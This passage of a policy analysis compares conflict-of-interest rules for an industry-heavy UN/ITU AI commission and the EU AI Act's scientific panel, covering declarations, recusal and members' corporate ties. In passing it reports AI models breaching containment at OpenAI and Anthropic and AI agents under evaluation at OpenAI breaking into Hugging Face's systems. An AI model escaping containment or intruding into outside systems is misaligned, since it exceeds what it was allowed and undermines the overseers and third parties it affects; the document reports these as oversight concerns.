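The usual conflict-of-interest rules on disclosure and recusal make little sense for members who are there to represent an interest. The public already knows that Huang has a stake in Nvidia, so he does not need to declare it on a form. If every member with an interest in AI infrastructure withdrew from discussions of it, the commission would be left without most of the people who could pay for that infrastructure.

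The WHO also exempts industry spokespersons from declarations, but it keeps them out of the assessment. On the Global Commission, executives help decide the conclusions, and one co-chairs the meeting.

Some interests are harder to see than Huang's. Lu Zhang and Chamath Palihapitiya run investment firms, and their job titles do not show which AI companies they have stakes in. Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic, so the three companies' seats are less independent than they look. A minister's government may be negotiating a cloud contract with another member's company. A short public register of members' investments in each other's companies, and of contracts between them, would disclose most of these interests.

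Balancing the commission's membership among sectors would address members' publicly known interests better than declarations of interest would. The commission would need at least eleven new members from outside business to bring companies below half of the seats, so adding one or two campaigners would not be enough.

Labelling the commission's output clearly would be easier. An official in a small country who reads, under a UN agency's logo, that governments should invest quickly in data centres might take this for neutral advice. Each call to action could list the members who endorsed it and state that it is a joint position of companies, governments and other organisations, not a scientific finding. It could also name the commission's donors and the amounts they gave, so that the official could see whether a company that sells data-centre equipment had paid for the work.

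### The open letter

In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, sent during the week of the first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Digital Rights Foundation, whose head, Nighat Dad, had sat on the Advisory Body.

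The signatories reminded the ITU that it helps carry on the work of the World Summit on the Information Society. That UN process established that governments and companies should not settle internet policy without universities, engineers and civil society. The signatories asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the commission, and for regular ways to contribute to its work. They also asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the Scientific Panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy.

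The letter called industry an "indispensable" participant and did not ask the ITU to remove any executives, cap company seats or publish funding and interests. Companies could still hold most of the seats if the ITU met every request in the letter.

Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital technology at the London School of Economics, signed the letter although she is a member of the UN's Scientific Panel. She told Stokel-Walker that organisations working on the ground are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. Giulio Coppi of Access Now complained that the summit had spent the week listening to what industry thinks "good" means. In April, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) had already accused the ITU's summit of corporate capture in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, because almost half of the previous year's speakers came from technology companies.

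The ITU does not appear to have replied in public, but the commission's website has changed. An earlier description of the commission included civil society among the groups it brings together. The later version leaves out civil society, which makes it more accurate, and adds that "new Commissioners are set to join", with a wider range of expertise and perspectives. This addition may mean that the ITU intends to meet the critics' main request, but the website does not name the new members or their sectors.

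### Salesforce on two UN bodies

Benioff co-chairs the commission, and Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, sits on the Scientific Panel. This is allowed because the limit of two members per affiliation applies only within the panel. The General Assembly appointed Savarese five months before the commission's launch, so the overlap is not evidence of a plan. Google and Microsoft also have people on both bodies.

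However, only Savarese has a boss who co-chairs the commission. The commission says its work will complement the panel's, so the two will probably cover the same subjects. If the panel found that AI agents were too unreliable for a use the commission was promoting, Savarese would have to endorse a finding that embarrassed his chief executive and could hurt sales of a Salesforce product.

The commission's description of its work also contains a small sign of Salesforce's influence. The commission plans to explore how "people, data, digital applications and AI agents work together". In the launch announcement, Salesforce describes its business as integrating "humans, agents, apps, and data". Both list the same four elements, which suit a seller of office software better than a body concerned with hunger and disease. This may be a coincidence, because many software companies use similar language,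 and there is no public record of who drafted the commission's text. An executive who co-chairs a commission can reasonably help write its plans, but if he did, the ITU should say so.

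## The EU's scientific panel and its rule of independence from AI providers

The EU gave companies no seats on its scientific panel, unlike the ITU, which gave them most of the seats on its commission. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 to advise it and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. No member may work for an AI provider, and the Commission must publish each member's declaration of interests.

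### Why the EU can be stricter

The panel is based on a binding law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. *Article 68* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires members to be independent of any AI provider and to make public declarations. It also obliges the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. The UN's disclosure clause, by contrast, has no office or procedure to enforce it.

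The panel's advice can also lead to action against a named company. If more than half of the members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide what to do. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes. Later steps include fines and removal from the market, according to an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

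In autumn 2026, the panel's members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

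An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly have helped write those questions. A Google employee would have been a problem too, because members working on a task may get access to documents that a competitor has had to hand over, including trade secrets. The UN's Scientific Panel cannot demand such documents, so this reason for excluding company employees is much weaker there.

### Which ties disqualify an expert

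A provider is any person, company, public authority or non-profit that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. The definition does not cover firms that only use AI or invest in its developers, so a partner in a fund that owns part of Anthropic would not automatically be ineligible for the panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employees of a provider, or having a contract with one, "which could affect their independence". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits that qualification and applies the ban from the day a candidate applies. Taken literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with a provider. The regulation avoids this but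 leaves the Commission to judge which contracts could affect independence.

The two documents together treat an expert's ties as follows.

| Tie | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Current job with a provider | She cannot be a member |
| Current consultancy or testing contract with a provider | She cannot be a member, at least if the contract could affect her independence |
| Job or consultancy in the field that ended within the past five years | She must declare it |
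| Research support within the past five years, to her or her research institution | She must declare it |
| Shares in a company in the field, worth over 10,000 euros or carrying at least 5 per cent of the votes | She must declare them |
| Relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child | She must declare those she knows about |

The panel's rules are more lenient about shares than about contracts. An expert with half a million euros in Alphabet shares must declare them but can still be appointed, while an expert with a small consultancy contract at Google cannot. On paper, the UN's general rules for experts on mission are stricter about shares, because they may require an expert to sell them or step aside.

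The rules also set no waiting period, so an engineer could leave OpenAI and apply a few days later. They don't stop a member from joining a company after her term, but while serving she must report "upcoming activities", which seem to include a job she has accepted.

### Who checks the declarations

1. Every applicant fills in a standard form, and the Commission rejects applications with incomplete ones. Besides the ties in the table, the form covers patents, expert testimony and posts in which the applicant defended an opinion on AI. It also covers posts at governments and non-profits with an interest in the field.
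2. Commission staff review the answers and compare them with public information, such as the applicant's publications. Answering "yes" to a question does not in itself disqualify anyone.
3. If they find a conflict, they either turn the applicant down or appoint her with restrictions. They may keep her out of certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes.
4. The Commission publishes the declarations and CVs of those it appoints.
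5. When a task comes up, the Commission consults the panel's chair and chooses members for it, taking possible conflicts into account.
6. Members update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules, and a reserve list supplies replacements.

This procedure settles most of what the UN resolution left open, but the public sees only part of it. The regulation requires the Commission to publish members' declarations, but not its decisions about their conflicts. Anyone can read that a member once worked for Microsoft, but may not be able to learn whether she stepped aside from a discussion of Microsoft's models. The Commission also asks search engines not to list the declarations, and promises to keep them online only while the member serves. A journalist trying to find out in 2030 who advised on a case in 2026 might therefore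 find no record.

The Commission also has a lot of control over the panel, because it selects the members, judges their conflicts of interest and assigns most of their tasks. If it wanted to favor a developer, it could assign lenient experts to the task. However, members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission cannot simply keep a subject from them.

### Can anyone manage these conflicts?

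Six months before the regulation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued that managing conflicts of interest would not be enough. In ICCL's letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." They wrote that AI providers had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly.

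Company funding of academics is a harder problem than employment. A company that pays for a professor's laboratory can influence her without telling her what to conclude, because she knows that her doctoral students depend on the grant and that the company can choose another laboratory when it ends. Stepping aside from one opinion on the company's model does not solve this, because she may want the company's goodwill for the rest of her career. If most of her colleagues have similar grants, the Commission will struggle to find a replacement without one.

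ICCL also argued that if the panel is not impartial, a company facing a penalty can ask a court to annul the decision. It pointed to a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma won a case of this kind against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. The agency lost even though it has some of the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of any public body. The Commission therefore has to worry about experts who are biased against the company under investigation, as well as those who are too friendly to it. If OpenAI faced a penalty, its lawyers would presumably look for panel members with ties to Anthropic or Google, or with a record of attacking OpenAI.

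The usual argument against banning everyone with company funding is that too few qualified people would remain. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) writes that the best AI researchers often have industry research grants or contracts for "red teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Zenner, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, finds these ties acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is "impartial as a group".

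That standard works for opinions but not for financial interests, going by the IPCC's distinction between bias and conflict of interest. Zenner's point about scarcity is stronger, especially in small fields such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

ICCL expected the Commission to have no difficulty finding independent experts, since public money already pays for many of Europe's best academics. But in the same letter, it quoted an American official who said it was "increasingly rare" to meet a truly neutral academic expert. Both could be true because the Commission needed only 60 people, though ICCL did not say how many candidates would pass its test. It suggested sending experts with conflicts of interest to the Advisory Forum, a separate body where companies and campaigners advise the Commission.

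Zenner was at least as worried about the nationality quotas. Member states had insisted on at least one expert per country where a suitable candidate applied, and on reserving four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and its close partners. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a specialist in the most advanced AI. If he is right, the quotas may have kept more expertise off the panel than the ban on company employees did.

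### The sixty members

The Commission had hundreds of applicants, according to Zenner, and filled all 60 seats. Most members work at universities, and the rest work in the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge. One member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

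A body can therefore fill its seats without any current employees of AI providers. The Commission did not try to exclude academics who have company funding, so it is still unknown whether a body could fill its seats without them too.

Industry representatives sit instead on the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). One co-chair represents commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The scientific panel can hold hearings with companies and others, and the Commission must publish the participants and the hearings' conclusions. Company employees can present evidence at these hearings, as industry spokespersons do at the WHO.

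The Commission has published all the members' biographies and declarations of interest in a single document on its website, which is more than the UN had done for its own panel by July 2026.

Yoshua Bengio sits on both the EU and UN panels, so the public can read the interests he declared to the EU but not those he disclosed to the UN. If his non-profit, LawZero, released a model in the EU, even for free, it would probably become a provider under EU rules. Bengio might then have to choose between LawZero and his seat on the EU panel.

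### A former OpenAI employee and a professor with a grant

Jacob Hilton, a British member of the panel, is a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. His job there therefore falls within the five years that applicants must declare, but it does not bar him from the panel. Miles Brundage was not barred either, although he worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, less than a year before applications closed.

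Hilton has also publicly opposed OpenAI, his former employer. According to Fortune, he and other former employees signed an open letter against its plan to become a for-profit company and joined a court filing that accused it of betraying its mission. This will reassure anyone worried about corporate capture, though OpenAI's lawyers might call it bias. If Hilton still owned OpenAI shares worth more than 10,000 euros, he would also have to declare those, and they would give him a financial reason to want the company to do well.

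This matters for tasks such as the requests for information to OpenAI. A former employee knows how the company records incidents and which vague answers to expect, so he could write better questions than most professors. The Commission may let him do so, keep him out of that task or restrict him in some other way. In its announcement, the Commission did not name the members who contributed questions, so the public cannot tell which option it chose.

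Suppose a professor at a European university runs a laboratory with a three-year grant from Google. Her university signed the agreement, so she has no contract with Google herself and can join the panel. She must declare the grant, and the Commission could keep her from drafting an opinion on Gemini. But if Google paid her directly to test Gemini during her term, she would probably have to give up the contract or her seat, even if the grant were worth a hundred times as much as the contract.

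Applicants must also declare support to "the research entity to which you belong", including help in kind, such as free computing power. For a professor, this might mean her laboratory, her department or the whole university. If it means the university, nearly every academic would have to answer "yes", since most large universities take some money from technology companies, and readers would learn very little from the answer. But a professor who declares only support to her laboratory could leave out a company that pays for her building but not her research. Asking for the amount of each grant and who controls it would help more than asking whether one exists.

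### What a UN body could copy

The UN could copy the declaration form almost unchanged. It would also need to publish the answers and name an office to review them, keep them up to date and decide when a member must step aside. None of this requires a treaty. Candidates could agree to publication when they accept a nomination, which would address most privacy objections. The UN could improve on the EU's version by publishing the restrictions it places on members and keeping old declarations online.

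The UN could also copy the EU's ban on company employees with little legal difficulty, since the General Assembly already bars UN staff from its Scientific Panel and could add another group. But the ban is workable in the EU partly because the EU has other ways to learn what companies know. If panel members need a developer's test results, they can ask the Commission to demand them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines a case in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the panel could not make OpenAI answer questions.

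A UN panel without company employees would therefore lose those employees' experience and get no new documents in return. The loss might be modest, because former employees have much of the same experience. The EU also pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, which makes it easier for them to turn down consultancy work from companies. UN panel members are unpaid, so a ban on company contracts would cost them more, especially those from universities with little research money.

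Court review is the hardest part of the EU rule for the UN panel to copy. A company can challenge a Commission decision that relied on biased advice, so the Commission risks losing a case if it ignores a conflict of interest. The UN panel's reports are not binding, and they give a company no decision to challenge. Governments, journalists and the panel's own members would have to press for enforcement of a copied rule, and they can do so only if they can read the declarations of interest.
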